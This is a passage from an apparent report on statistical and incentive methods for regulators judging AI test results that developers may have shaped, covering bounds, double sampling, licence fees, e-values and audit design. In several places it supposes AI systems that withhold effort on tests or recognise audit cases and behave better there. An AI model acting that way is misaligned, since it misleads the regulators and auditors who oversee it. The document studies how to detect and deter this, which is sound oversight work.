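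The regulator's set isn't rectangular, because it has no member under which both scores are alarming. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) shows how to make such a set rectangular by treating its members as a panel of experts and adding new experts, while those already on the panel each keep a veto.

In the example, one of the new experts would put the probability of danger at 63.6% after either score, and therefore also before the test. Another would put it at 7.7% throughout. The regulator's starting estimate would widen from 20% to a range of 7.7% to 63.6%, and it would refuse release from the outset. This removes the reversal, but it discards the 20% estimate, which was the one thing the regulator was sure of, and raises the average loss from 2.2 to 3.2. A rectangular set makes more sense if the regulator never had an overall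 estimate. It might instead have separate rough figures, taken from different studies, for systems that score low and systems that score high, in which case both figures could be at their worst together.

Kovach thinks some reversals are reasonable, because a result can discredit some of the priors. Under his rule, a person keeps only the priors that assigned the result at least a certain fraction of the highest probability any prior assigned it. If the regulator sets that fraction at one half, the range after either score is 7.7% to 29.7%, and the regulator allows limited release as planned. If it sets the fraction at one, the rule becomes maximum likelihood updating, and the regulator reverses in the other direction, allowing general release after either score. Whether this regulator reverses therefore depends on the fraction it chooses, which the evidence doesn't determine.

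### Ways out

A regulator that wants to keep its 20% estimate has four ways of avoiding the reversal.

| Way out | Decision after either score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a plan before the test | Limited release | May ignore a useful score |
| Update by Hanany and Klibanoff's rules | Limited release | Beliefs depend on earlier plans |
| Decline the report | Limited release | Loses whatever else the report contains |
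| Use a single prior | Limited release, for a wide range of priors | The prior may lack evidence |

To commit to a plan, the regulator compares whole plans before seeing the score. If it planned general release after a low score and refusal after a high one, its average loss would be 1.3 on the face-value reading but 5.1 on the withheld-effort reading. Limited release after either score has an average loss of 2.2 on both readings, which is the lowest worst-case loss of any plan. The regulator can publish this plan and keep to it. Cheng's result about the politician and the voter gives it another reason to do so, because a developer that also judges by the worst case then gains nothing from being vague. The regulator can include in the plan what would reopen the decision, such as proof that the model was holding back.

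Committing to a plan in advance doesn't fix every fault of worst-case decisions. In the more realistic version of the test, dangerous systems that withhold effort always score low, so under the withheld-effort reading only safe systems score high. The best advance plan still allows limited release after either score, because refusing high scorers would be wasteful if that reading were true. But under the face-value reading, a high scorer has a 63.6% chance of being dangerous, and a regulator that gave this reading even a 25% probability would refuse release after a high score.

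Hanany and Klibanoff's update rules, from 2007 and 2009, lead to the same decisions as committing to a plan in advance. They preserve dynamic consistency but give up consequentialism. In one version, the regulator keeps only the mixtures of the two readings under which its plan is still best. After a low score, these are the mixtures that put the probability of danger between 10% and 30%.

The range then depends on what the regulator could plan. If it had no power to refuse release, limited release would be its most cautious option, and it could keep every mixture that puts the danger at 10% or more. The same low score would then give a range of 10% to 63.6%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people who update this way distort their beliefs to fit their earlier choices. Siniscalchi replies that the approach is meant to depend on earlier plans, though he shares some of their misgivings about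 giving up consequentialism. Another agency might mistake the range for a plain estimate of risk, so the regulator should give other agencies the original set and the score.

If the regulator can't bind itself, it might decline to read the ambiguous report. It expects an average loss of 3.2 if it reads the report and 2.2 if it doesn't, so by its own estimate it should accept a loss of up to 1 to stay uninformed. Declining would be a poor policy because the report may contain other facts the regulator needs, and developers would soon notice that a clear fail leads to refusal while an unreadable report still gets them a limited release.

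The last option is to return to a single prior. The regulator doesn't need to show that the probability of the face-value reading is exactly 50%, because any probability from 30% to 70% supports limited release after either score. Bastianello and colleagues object that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best expert from a panel. This objection matters less when most plausible experts would make the same decision. If the regulator's evidence can't show that the probability is in that range, a single prior hides that uncertainty, and finding out how the model behaved would help more than any updating rule.

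### Why the order of moves matters

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, suggest a way to choose between the advance plan and the later worst-case decision. They begin with a person who sees a signal and then has to predict whether an event will happen. The event happens two-thirds of the time, but its connection to the signal is completely unknown. The best advance plan is to predict the event whatever the signal, which is wrong one-third of the time. Once the signal has arrived, though, the event could have any probability from 0 to 100%, so someone who judges by the worst case tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

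Grünwald and Halpern turn this into a game against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the set and wants the person to lose. If the bookie must pick before the signal appears, the advance plan is right both before and after the signal. If the bookie can pick afterwards, the later worst-case decision is right both before and after. The reversal comes from planning for the first game and then acting as if playing the second, and neither game contains one on its own. In the second game, the person can also have a good reason to avoid the signal, because the bookie sees it too and may make better use of it.

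In the regulator's version of the first game, an opponent chooses which reading of the test is true before anyone sees a score. Under either reading, 20% of systems are dangerous and limited release has an average loss of 2.2. In the second game, the opponent chooses after seeing the score, so it can make the withheld-effort reading true after a low score and the face-value reading true after a high one. The probability of danger could then be 63.6% whatever the score. The regulator therefore can't rely on the 20% estimate in this game, and refusal has the best worst case of the three decisions even before the score is known. A regulator that makes its set rectangular is in effect assuming that it faces the second game.

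Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most decision-makers don't face an opponent who chooses probabilities to hurt them, and regulators rarely do. But a regulator can still ask what was already fixed when the score arrived. Whether a model holds back on a test depends on how its developer trained it, which is normally settled by then. This corresponds to the first game, so the regulator should keep to its plan.

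The second game fits better if the developer can see the score and then replace the model, change the scoring rule or choose which of several saved versions to release. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the developer to deposit the exact model and the scoring rule before the test. The developer can still offer a new explanation of the score afterwards, but an explanation doesn't change which reading is true, so the regulator has no reason to abandon the plan unless the explanation comes with new evidence.

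## Inference methods for results that may have been shaped

Suppose a developer planned 400 test tasks but reported results for only 100, and the model failed dangerously on 5 of those. Nobody outside the company knows why the other 300 results are missing. The regulator wants to know the failure rate across all 400 tasks, and its estimate depends on what it assumes about the missing results.

### Worst-case bounds

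The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with no assumption about the missing results. If none of the 300 missing results is a failure, the failure rate is 5/400, or 1.25%. If all of them are, it is 305/400, or 76.25%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the width of this kind of range equals the share of results that are missing, here 75%. If the 100 reported results are accurate and the plan really contained 400 tasks, the true rate must lie inside the range, whatever the developer's motives.

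More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. As Manski points out, only better data can do that. If the developer had planned 4,000 tasks and reported 1,000, with 50 failures, the range would be the same.

Such wide ranges are unpopular. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski argues that reporting a wide range is honest about what the data show. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. An analyst can therefore add assumptions one at a time and show how much each narrows the range. The figures below ignore chance error.

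| Assumption about the 300 missing results | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% to 76.25% |
| 200 were lost for reasons unrelated to the results | 2.5% to 52.5% |
| At most 43 are missing because of what they showed | 4.5% to 15.2% |
| All are missing for unrelated reasons | 5% |

If the 200 results were lost in a server fault, for instance, they should contain the same share of failures as the rest, so the regulator can leave them out and calculate the bounds for the other 200 tasks. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses this reasoning in a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's results were missing only because of careless record-keeping.

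The regulator usually won't know how many results are missing for innocent reasons. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, derive bounds for medical and social studies with this problem. A regulator could use the same idea to work out how much concealment it would take to change a conclusion. Suppose the regulator accepts a failure rate of up to 15% and the developer reports 5%. The true rate would be over the limit if the developer had deliberately withheld 43 failures, about one in seven of the missing results, and the rest were missing for unrelated reasons.

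Evidence from several sources can also narrow the range. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70%, 20 to 60% and 50 to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50 and 60%. A regulator could combine reports from three laboratories in this way, but only if the laboratories measured the same thing, which is doubtful when they use different harnesses or elicitation methods.

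### Checking a random sample of what is missing

The regulator can get a better estimate by examining a random sample of the missing tasks. If it draws 30 of the 300 and finds 3 failures, it can estimate that about 30 of the 300 are failures. Adding the 5 already reported gives an estimated failure rate of 35/400, or 8.75%.

The 95% interval runs from 3.25% to 20.5%. If the 300 tasks contained fewer than 8 failures, the chance of finding three or more in a sample of 30 would be below 2.5%. If they contained more than 77, the chance of finding three or fewer would also be below 2.5%. Adding the 5 known failures to this range of 8 to 77 gives a total of 13 to 82. Checking 30 tasks has narrowed the range from 75 percentage points to about 17, but the range still includes the 15% limit. If the regulator checked 100 tasks and found 10 failures, the whole interval would fall below 15%.

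Statisticians call this double sampling. Hansen and Hurwitz (reprinted 2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, recommend it for surveys in which some people don't return the questionnaire. According to *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), the follow-up sample must be random, the follow-up must succeed, and every group of missing cases must be reachable. The method is also easier to justify if the follow-up collects data in a different way from the original study. A regulator should run the tasks itself, on the same version of the model and with the same scoring rule, because asking the developer for 30 old results means relying on whoever left them out.

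If some follow-up tasks can't be run, the regulator can apply worst-case bounds to those tasks alone. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017), Coppock, Gerber and colleagues developed this approach for experiments. Suppose only 24 of the 30 tasks can be run, and 3 of those are failures. Before allowing for chance error, the estimated failure rate is 8.75% if the other 6 are all successes and 23.75% if they are all failures.

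### Finding the point at which the decision changes

When a regulator has only a reported pass and suspects that the result was shaped, it can do a sensitivity analysis, calculating its posterior for different amounts of shaping to find the point at which its decision would change. In the running example, the regulator starts with a 20% probability of danger and allows general release at 10% or below. The table considers two things a developer might do after a fail, which are to rerun the test once without disclosing it or to report a pass anyway.

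| Chance that the developer would do this after a fail | Danger if it secretly retries once | Danger if it reports a pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| 75% | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 20.0% |

To calculate the middle column, let *r* be the chance of a secret retry. A dangerous system passes the first run 30% of the time, and has another 30% chance if it fails and the developer retries. The developer therefore has a pass to report with probability 0.3 + 0.21*r* if the system is dangerous, compared with 0.9 + 0.09*r* if it is safe. The posterior reaches 10% when *r* is about 59%. It also reaches 10% when the chance of a false report is only about 15%, which matches the trust weight of 0.85 found earlier.

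These two figures are more useful than any single posterior. The regulator only has to judge whether a secret retry was more or less likely than 59%, and computing records might settle that. Limited release is justified in every row of the table, so disputes about these kinds of shaping need not delay it. The same method produced the trust weight of about 0.926 at which a perfect score turned from reassuring to worrying. However, a sensitivity analysis covers only the kinds of shaping the analyst thought to include, and the table shows that the kind can matter as much as the amount.

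### Estimating the selection from the results themselves

With enough published results, an analyst can estimate how much selection took place instead of assuming it. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) does this for scientific journals, which are more likely to publish statistically significant results, meaning those too far from zero to be likely due to chance. The usual cutoff is 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

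Andrews and Kasy give the example of a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. Readers then see too many estimates that luck has pushed over the cutoff. To correct a published estimate, Andrews and Kasy look for the true effect that would make it the median of the results the journal would publish. An estimate of 2 standard errors shrinks to about 0.7, while an estimate of 4 hardly changes, because a result that strong didn't need luck to be published. The same correction would apply to the results of a developer that studied many safeguards and published mainly the studies in which the safeguards worked.

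To make this correction, the analyst needs to know how much less often insignificant results are published than significant ones. Andrews and Kasy estimate this in two ways. One compares original experiments with their replications. Without selection, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. If the published record contains 60 pairs of the first kind and 6 of the second, insignificant originals have been published about a tenth as often as significant ones. The analyst doesn't need to know how many studies went unpublished. The other way compares large and small studies. Without selection, small studies should give the same results as large ones but with more noise, so a shortage of insignificant results among the small studies indicates selection. This works only if the true effects don't differ systematically between large and small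 studies.

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had repeated. With the first method, they estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The second method gave 3.8%. After correction for this selection, the 95% intervals for 12 of the experiments included zero, up from two.

AI reports are harder to correct in this way. Even with 18 repeated experiments, the 2.9% had a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so significant results could have been about 12 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, or vastly more likely. A regulator with five reports, on different abilities and from companies with different habits, would learn much less. Few reports describe a test fully enough for someone else to repeat it. Developers may also test more thoroughly when early results look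 worrying, which would violate the assumption behind the comparison of large and small studies.

The correction also assumes that the individual results are honest. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, study researchers who also adjust their results to get them published. Repeating a whole experiment until it succeeds always increases the average bias of published estimates. Small adjustments, such as changing which outliers to drop, increase the bias when selection for publication is weak but reduce it when selection is strong, because strong selection leaves mostly exaggerated estimates in print and small adjustments add near misses pushed just over the cutoff. Cai and colleagues estimate that such practices may have reduced the bias by as much as 54% in data on behavioural "nudges" but increased it by 27% in data on development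 aid. So if a regulator learns that developers adjust their scoring rules, it can't tell from that alone whether a standard correction is too small or too large. Cai and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make the practice desirable, since it has other harms, such as more false positives.

### Results that share a flaw

Even honest results can seem more precise than they are. With 5 failures in 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the failure rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points. But suppose the developer wrote the 100 tasks as five versions each of 20 templates, and all five failures came from one template. The test then effectively has 20 observations, including one failure, and the standard error is 5 points. An analyst can account for this by calculating the failure rate for each template and treating those 20 rates as the data.

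The same mistake does more damage when a regulator combines several reports. Suppose five laboratories test a model for harmful answers and find an average rate of 8%, each with a chance error of 2 points. If the results are independent, the standard error of the average is 2/√5, or 0.9 points, and the 95% interval is 6.2% to 9.8%. Now suppose that all five used the same automated grader, whose own error has a typical size of 3 points. Averaging doesn't reduce that error, because it pushes every laboratory's result in the same direction:

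standard error = √(2²/5 + 3²) = 3.1 points

The interval is now 1.9% to 14.1%. With a hundred laboratories, the standard error would still be 3 points, and their close agreement would not show whether the grader is accurate. Having people check a sample of the grader's decisions would help more than adding a sixth laboratory.

Multiplying likelihood ratios leads to the same error when the results are not independent. Three independent passes on the honest test lower the probability of danger from 20% to 0.9%. If three laboratories merely rescored the same set of answers in the same way, their results count as a single pass, which lowers the probability only to 7.7%. The correct probability usually lies between these figures, so the regulator needs to know what the laboratories had in common, including prompts, software, graders and the saved version of the model.

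### When smaller updates work better

All of these methods require a model of how the results came about, and every model the regulator considers may be wrong. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that someone in this position can do better by moving only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

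Here γ is a weight that gets smaller as results accumulate, for example 1/*n* after the *n*th result.

Their example can be adapted to a system that hides its ability. Suppose a dangerous system scores low on two-thirds of tests, but the regulator believes that dangerous systems score low only 10% of the time and safe ones 90%, so it treats each low score as strong evidence of safety. As testing continues, a Bayesian regulator becomes certain that the system is safe. The cautious regulator settles at a 29% probability of danger, because at that value it predicts the same two-thirds rate of low scores that it observes. This estimate is still too low, but the regulator would refuse general release.

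This protection has a drawback when the regulator's model is inexact but favors the correct conclusion. Suppose the dangerous system scores high on two-thirds of tests, and the regulator believes that dangerous systems do so 90% of the time and safe ones 10%. A Bayesian correctly becomes certain that the system is dangerous, while the cautious regulator's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous stops at 71%. If safe systems score high a third of the time, the cautious regulator's estimate for a safe one settles at 29%, so that system could never get general release. If one of the regulator's models is exactly right, both regulators eventually learn whether the system is dangerous.

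How the regulator makes its updates smaller also matters. Bervoets and colleagues find that merely weakening the evidence, for example by taking the square root of each likelihood ratio, leads to the same false certainty, only more slowly. Their main result concerns the long run, so it may not help much when a regulator has only three reports. The regulator may get more use from their suggestion that an estimate that doesn't settle near 0 or 100% after many results is a sign that the model is wrong.

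Telling staff to "update less" across the board could also do harm. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, starting from a probability of 50%. People updated too much when the correct answer was below about 64% and too little when it was above. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. People would therefore probably underreact to a pass on the honest test, which should raise confidence in safety from 50% to 75%, and overreact to the best of five hidden attempts, which justifies only 55%. If officials behave like these participants, they need to be more cautious about weak, shaped results, but not about strong ones.

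### From a range to a decision

Suppose the analysis leaves two readings of a report. If the report is accurate, the probability that the system is dangerous is 5%. If the model held back, the probability is 50%. The losses are the same as in the previous section. General release has a loss of 16 if the system is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Limited release has a loss of 7 if the system is dangerous and 1 if it is safe, and refusal has a loss of 0 if it is dangerous and 4 if it is safe.

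Manski compares three rules for such cases. One is the worst-case rule from the previous section. Under the least-regret rule, the regulator works out how much worse each decision could turn out than the best decision if the true reading were known, and picks the one for which that maximum gap is smallest. Under the averaging rule, the regulator assigns each reading a probability. This table uses 10% for the reading in which the model held back.

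| Decision | Cost if danger is 5% | Cost if danger is 50% | Worst cost | Largest regret | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | **1.52** |
| Limited release | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **2.0** | 1.57 |
| Refusal | 3.8 | 2.0 | **3.8** | 3.0 | 3.62 |

Each rule leads to a different decision. The worst-case rule leads to refusal because 3.8 is slightly less than 4.0, even though the loss from refusal is 2.5 higher than from limited release if the report is accurate. The averaging rule leads to general release, but it would lead to limited release if the probability that the model held back rose from 10% to just over 11%. A regulator that can defend a probability well away from 11% should average. If it can't, least regret is more sensible here because it accounts for the harm from needless refusal without requiring a probability.

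Manski also points out that a decision-maker can spread the risk by treating parts of a population differently. If the regulator allowed limited release to only two-thirds of eligible customers, the largest regret would fall from 2.0 to 1.3. This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of customers, which would be false if a single customer could cause a disaster.

The least-regret rule doesn't prevent the reversal described in the previous section. In that example, the probability of danger ranged from 7.7% to 63.6% after either score. A regulator that applied the rule after seeing the score would refuse release, because refusal has a largest regret of 2.5, compared with 3.4 for limited release. If it compared whole plans before the test, it would choose limited release after either score, with a largest regret of 0.9. The regulator therefore must decide when to apply its rule as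 well as which rule to use.

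## Rules that make developers bear the cost of failing

A regulator can also learn from a developer's willingness to take a test, if the developer loses something by failing. If testing is free and passing brings permission to sell, every developer will want to take the test, even one that knows its system is dangerous. But if developers must pay a fee that they recover only by passing, those that expect to fail will prefer not to take it.

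### A licence as a bet

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, worked out how large the fee has to be. In economists' terms, the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent, who knows things the principal can't observe. The regulator announces the fee and what the developer will earn for each result. The developer then decides whether to enter, and takes the test only if it does.

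Suppose entry costs 1 and a pass on the honest test earns a licence worth 3.33. Dangerous systems pass at most 30% of the time, so a developer that knows its system is dangerous expects to receive at most 1 and make no profit. Safe systems pass 90% of the time, so a developer that knows its system is safe expects to receive 3.

If every developer in the running example responded this way, only the 800 safe systems would enter, and the regulator would learn more from the decision to enter than from the result. The regulator must still pay by result, because if it began releasing every system that entered, developers of dangerous systems would enter too. The fee also helps when it deters only some of these developers. If half of the 200 dangerous systems enter, 11.1% of entrants are dangerous, and the dangerous share of systems that pass is 4.0%, compared with 7.7% without a fee.

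The fee stops working if a pass is worth too much. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a drug trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

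Bates and colleagues applied the same calculation to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives a company's expected profit from testing a drug it knows is useless.

| Rule for approval | Useless drugs approved | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
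| One trial, stricter standard | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the agency's usual practice, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits and reputational damage. It still shows why a standard that suits an ordinary product may be too weak for a very profitable one. If general release of an AI system were worth 1,000 times the fee, the test could pass at most one dangerous system in 1,000, but the honest test passes 300.

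### E-values and staged release

A developer that pays the fee is in effect betting against the claim that its system is dangerous. In testing by betting, a person tests a claim by betting against it at odds that would be no better than fair if the claim were true, so a large win is evidence against the claim.

An e-value is the payout per unit staked, defined formally as a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 whenever the claim is true. In the example, it is 3.33 after a pass and 0 after a fail, so its average for a dangerous system is 0.3 × 3.33 = 1. Bates and colleagues show that a licence removes the expected profit from knowingly entering a bad product exactly when its payments, divided by the fee, form an e-value.

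The inverse of the likelihood ratio is also an e-value. A pass is three times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, and a fail is one-seventh as likely, so the average payoff for a dangerous system is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. The developer of a safe system earns slightly less on average from this bet than from the all-or-nothing one, 2.71 instead of 3. But a fail leaves the developer with one-seventh of its stake, which it can bet on another run.

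*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to tests that a developer can stop whenever it likes. In the example, each pass multiplies the evidence by 3 and each fail divides it by 7. Because every run counts, including the fails, the chance that a dangerous system's evidence ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, however long the developer continues. With ten hidden retries, by contrast, 97% of dangerous systems had a pass to report.

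A regulator can use this limit to release a system in stages. Suppose it allows limited release when the evidence reaches 3 and general release when it reaches 27. A dangerous system reaches these levels at most one time in 3 and one time in 27. If the fee is 1, limited release can be worth up to 1.5 and general release a further 13.5, because

1.5/3 + 13.5/27 = 1

The developer of a dangerous system therefore expects no profit, while a safe system almost certainly reaches both levels eventually. Making the first stage more valuable leaves less for the second. Chugg and colleagues assume that the developer pays a single fee at the start and nothing for each run. A developer paid in stages keeps what it has earned even if later results are bad.

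### Requirements that no licence can enforce

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which requirements a regulator can enforce this way when it sees only a system's outputs. They describe each provider by its evidence distribution, the probabilities of the test results its system could produce. An ideal menu of licences deters every non-compliant provider and offers every compliant one a profit. They prove that such a menu exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, which must include its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Here the credal set describes what the rule forbids rather than what the regulator believes.

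To see why mixtures matter, suppose a model must refuse at least 80% of dangerous biology requests and at least 80% of dangerous hacking requests.

| System | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 100% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 85% | 85% | Yes |

Under any licence, the mixture's expected payment is the average of the payments for A and B, so if neither model can expect to recover the fee of 1, the mixture can't either. A single model that refused 85% of both kinds of request would produce the same evidence as the mixture, so any menu that deters both A and B also deters that model.

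The proof of the converse is geometric. If the forbidden set contains all its mixtures and its boundary, a flat surface can separate it from any distribution outside it. Singh and colleagues use that surface to construct a licence that pays, on average, at most the fee to every provider whose distribution is in the set and more than the fee to the provider with the outside distribution.

A single minimum standard causes no difficulty, because two models that each refuse too few biology requests can't average out to one that refuses enough. A checklist forbids every model that misses any item, so its forbidden set combines several sets, one for each item, and mixtures of their members can fall outside all of them. Rules about a system's accuracy for its worst-served group have the same problem.

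The regulator could also forbid the mixtures, but that would exclude the honest 85% model. It could instead require an average refusal rate above 85%, which rules out A, B and their mixture but allows a model that refuses 100% of biology requests and only 75% of hacking requests. Whether the mixture is an evasion depends on the harm. If each request does separate damage, the mixture does stop 85% of them. If an attacker can repeat a request until the weaker model answers, the mixture's average refusal rate understates the danger.

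Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a simulated provider mixed three forbidden distributions equally. A regulator that tested against each of the three separately granted a licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures did not.

The second experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. With a fee of 15, the developer of that model never recovered its cost, but the licence for a model trained not to rely on the background grew to the maximum of 250. However, the regulator had built its forbidden set from the ordinary model and a random guesser, so the experiment doesn't show that the regulator would have caught an unfamiliar fault.

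In the third, the regulator allowed a simulated system's treatment of two groups to differ by at most 0.6. Providers with a difference of 0.45 or less took part, but some at about 0.5 might stay out despite meeting the limit, because the score used for licensing overstated the difference.

### Delegation contracts and error budgets

A provider can also pass a test honestly and then use the system for something else. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes tying approval to a delegation contract. The contract specifies the exact system, including its prompts and tools, and sets a maximum failure rate for a declared mix of uses. It also defines when the approval lapses, for example on a set date or after a monitoring alarm.

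A developer could make its system look better by declaring that customers will use it mainly for easy tasks. deVadoss proposes charging developers a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the declared mix of tasks matches actual use. In simulations without the penalty, systems whose true failure rate exceeded the 5% limit won approval 45.7% of the time. With a penalty weight ten times the value of approval, the rate was 0.2%, about the same as when developers declared the mix honestly.

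When developers keep returning with new versions, an error budget limits how often the regulator approves systems it should have rejected. deVadoss simulated runs of 24 applications with three ways of spending a 5% budget. About 70% of the systems were acceptable, and the rest failed exactly at the limit.

| Budget rule | Acceptable systems approved | Runs with at least one false approval | False approvals as a share of all approvals |
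|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the budget at each application | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Allow 5% every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Spend the budget on tests and earn some back with each approval | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

The earn-back rule did slightly worse than the fixed 5% rule on all three measures. But unlike the fixed rule, it guarantees that the share in the last column will stay below about 5% in other conditions too.

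In another simulation, a system that failed 6% of the time, but recognised every audit case and cut its failures there by 60%, won approval 74% of the time. That fell to 0.2% when the auditor secretly chose cases from real use. In a further simulation, a system failed 15% of the time in a small group of cases that made up 1% of its use. An audit of 400 cases approved it 85% of the time, and checking the small group properly would take an audit of 31,200 cases. In the last simulation, a regulator that counted only incidents favoured switching a system off even when the replacement cost more than the failures it prevented.

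All five studies are synthetic, and none tests a language model or a working product. deVadoss designed the simulations after drafting the mathematical results, so they illustrate those results but don't test them independently. The proposal also leaves two attacks open. A developer that controls the judging of audited cases can corrupt the audit, and the declared mix can become out of date if the system's behaviour changes how people use it.

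### When the assumptions fail

The licence works best if developers know how dangerous their systems are, but Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom have such knowledge. The licence is much less of a deterrent to developers that are unsure. If a pass is worth 3.33 and the fee is 1, a developer that is 90% sure its system is dangerous still expects to receive 1.20, so it enters.

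*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies developers that have only a private estimate. The regulator offers several contracts at different prices, and the developer's choice reveals something about that estimate. With the honest test, a menu of such contracts could reproduce the regulator's own limits of 10% and 30%.

| Contract | Fee | Value after a pass | Who prefers it |
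|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 1.20 | 1.50 | Developers that put the danger below 10% |
| Limited release | 0.36 | 0.50 | Those that put it between 10% and 30% |
| None | 0 | 0 | Those that put it above 30% |

Even a developer certain that its system is safe expects a profit of only 0.15. The regulator would also need a way to hold each release to the stated value, such as a cap on profits. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also model developers with private beliefs, and work out what strength of evidence the regulator should require. They checked their model against public data on drug approvals, which gives this part of the theory some empirical support.

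Developers might not simply maximise expected profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) includes attitudes to risk in the decision to enter. A cautious developer with a dangerous system still stays out, as Bates and colleagues show, but a cautious developer with a safe one may stay out too. A company close to bankruptcy or racing a rival might enter even if it would lose money on average. If all such companies entered, the regulator would learn nothing from entry and would have to rely on the test result alone.

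The fee may also be tiny compared with the harm a system does after release. Making the developer liable for that harm works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a system that has a 20% chance of causing harm of 100. Full liability would cost the developer 20 on average, which would deter release. If the developer has only 30 in assets, its expected cost is 6, so it releases the system.

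The regulator could require a bond, which the developer deposits in advance and loses if the harm occurs. In this example, a bond of 50 would remove the expected profit. A company with only 30 would need a guarantor, who would have a reason to examine the system. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged more for riskier systems, but they would have to judge the risk from the same ambiguous results. Neither bonds nor insurance can cover harm too large for anyone to pay for, or harm that nobody can trace to a particular system. Staged release helps more in these cases because it limits how many people a system can affect before more evidence arrives.

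None of these remedies makes the licence work if the developer can shape the evidence. If it can secretly take the test five times for one fee, a dangerous system gets a pass 83% of the time, and its developer expects to receive 2.77. To deter that developer, the regulator would have to cut the value of a pass to 1.20, which would leave the developer of a safe system a profit of 0.20. If developers can train their systems on the test questions until the systems always pass, safe and dangerous systems produce identical evidence, and no fee can separate them.

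## Audit designs: who tests, what is kept secret and how often

In an audit, someone other than the developer tests the system or checks the developer's tests, which takes away some of the developer's control over the evidence. How much control the developer loses depends on who hires the auditor, what the developer knows in advance, how often the auditor returns and how much of the system the auditor can inspect. The best field evidence on these choices comes from factories in India. The evidence for AI is mainly theorems and simulations, with a few observations of real audits.

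### Who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking them all.

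Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
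- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, 56% of the plants with a clean report were over the limit. A clean report should therefore have barely changed the estimate of a regulator that already put the chance of a violation at 59%.

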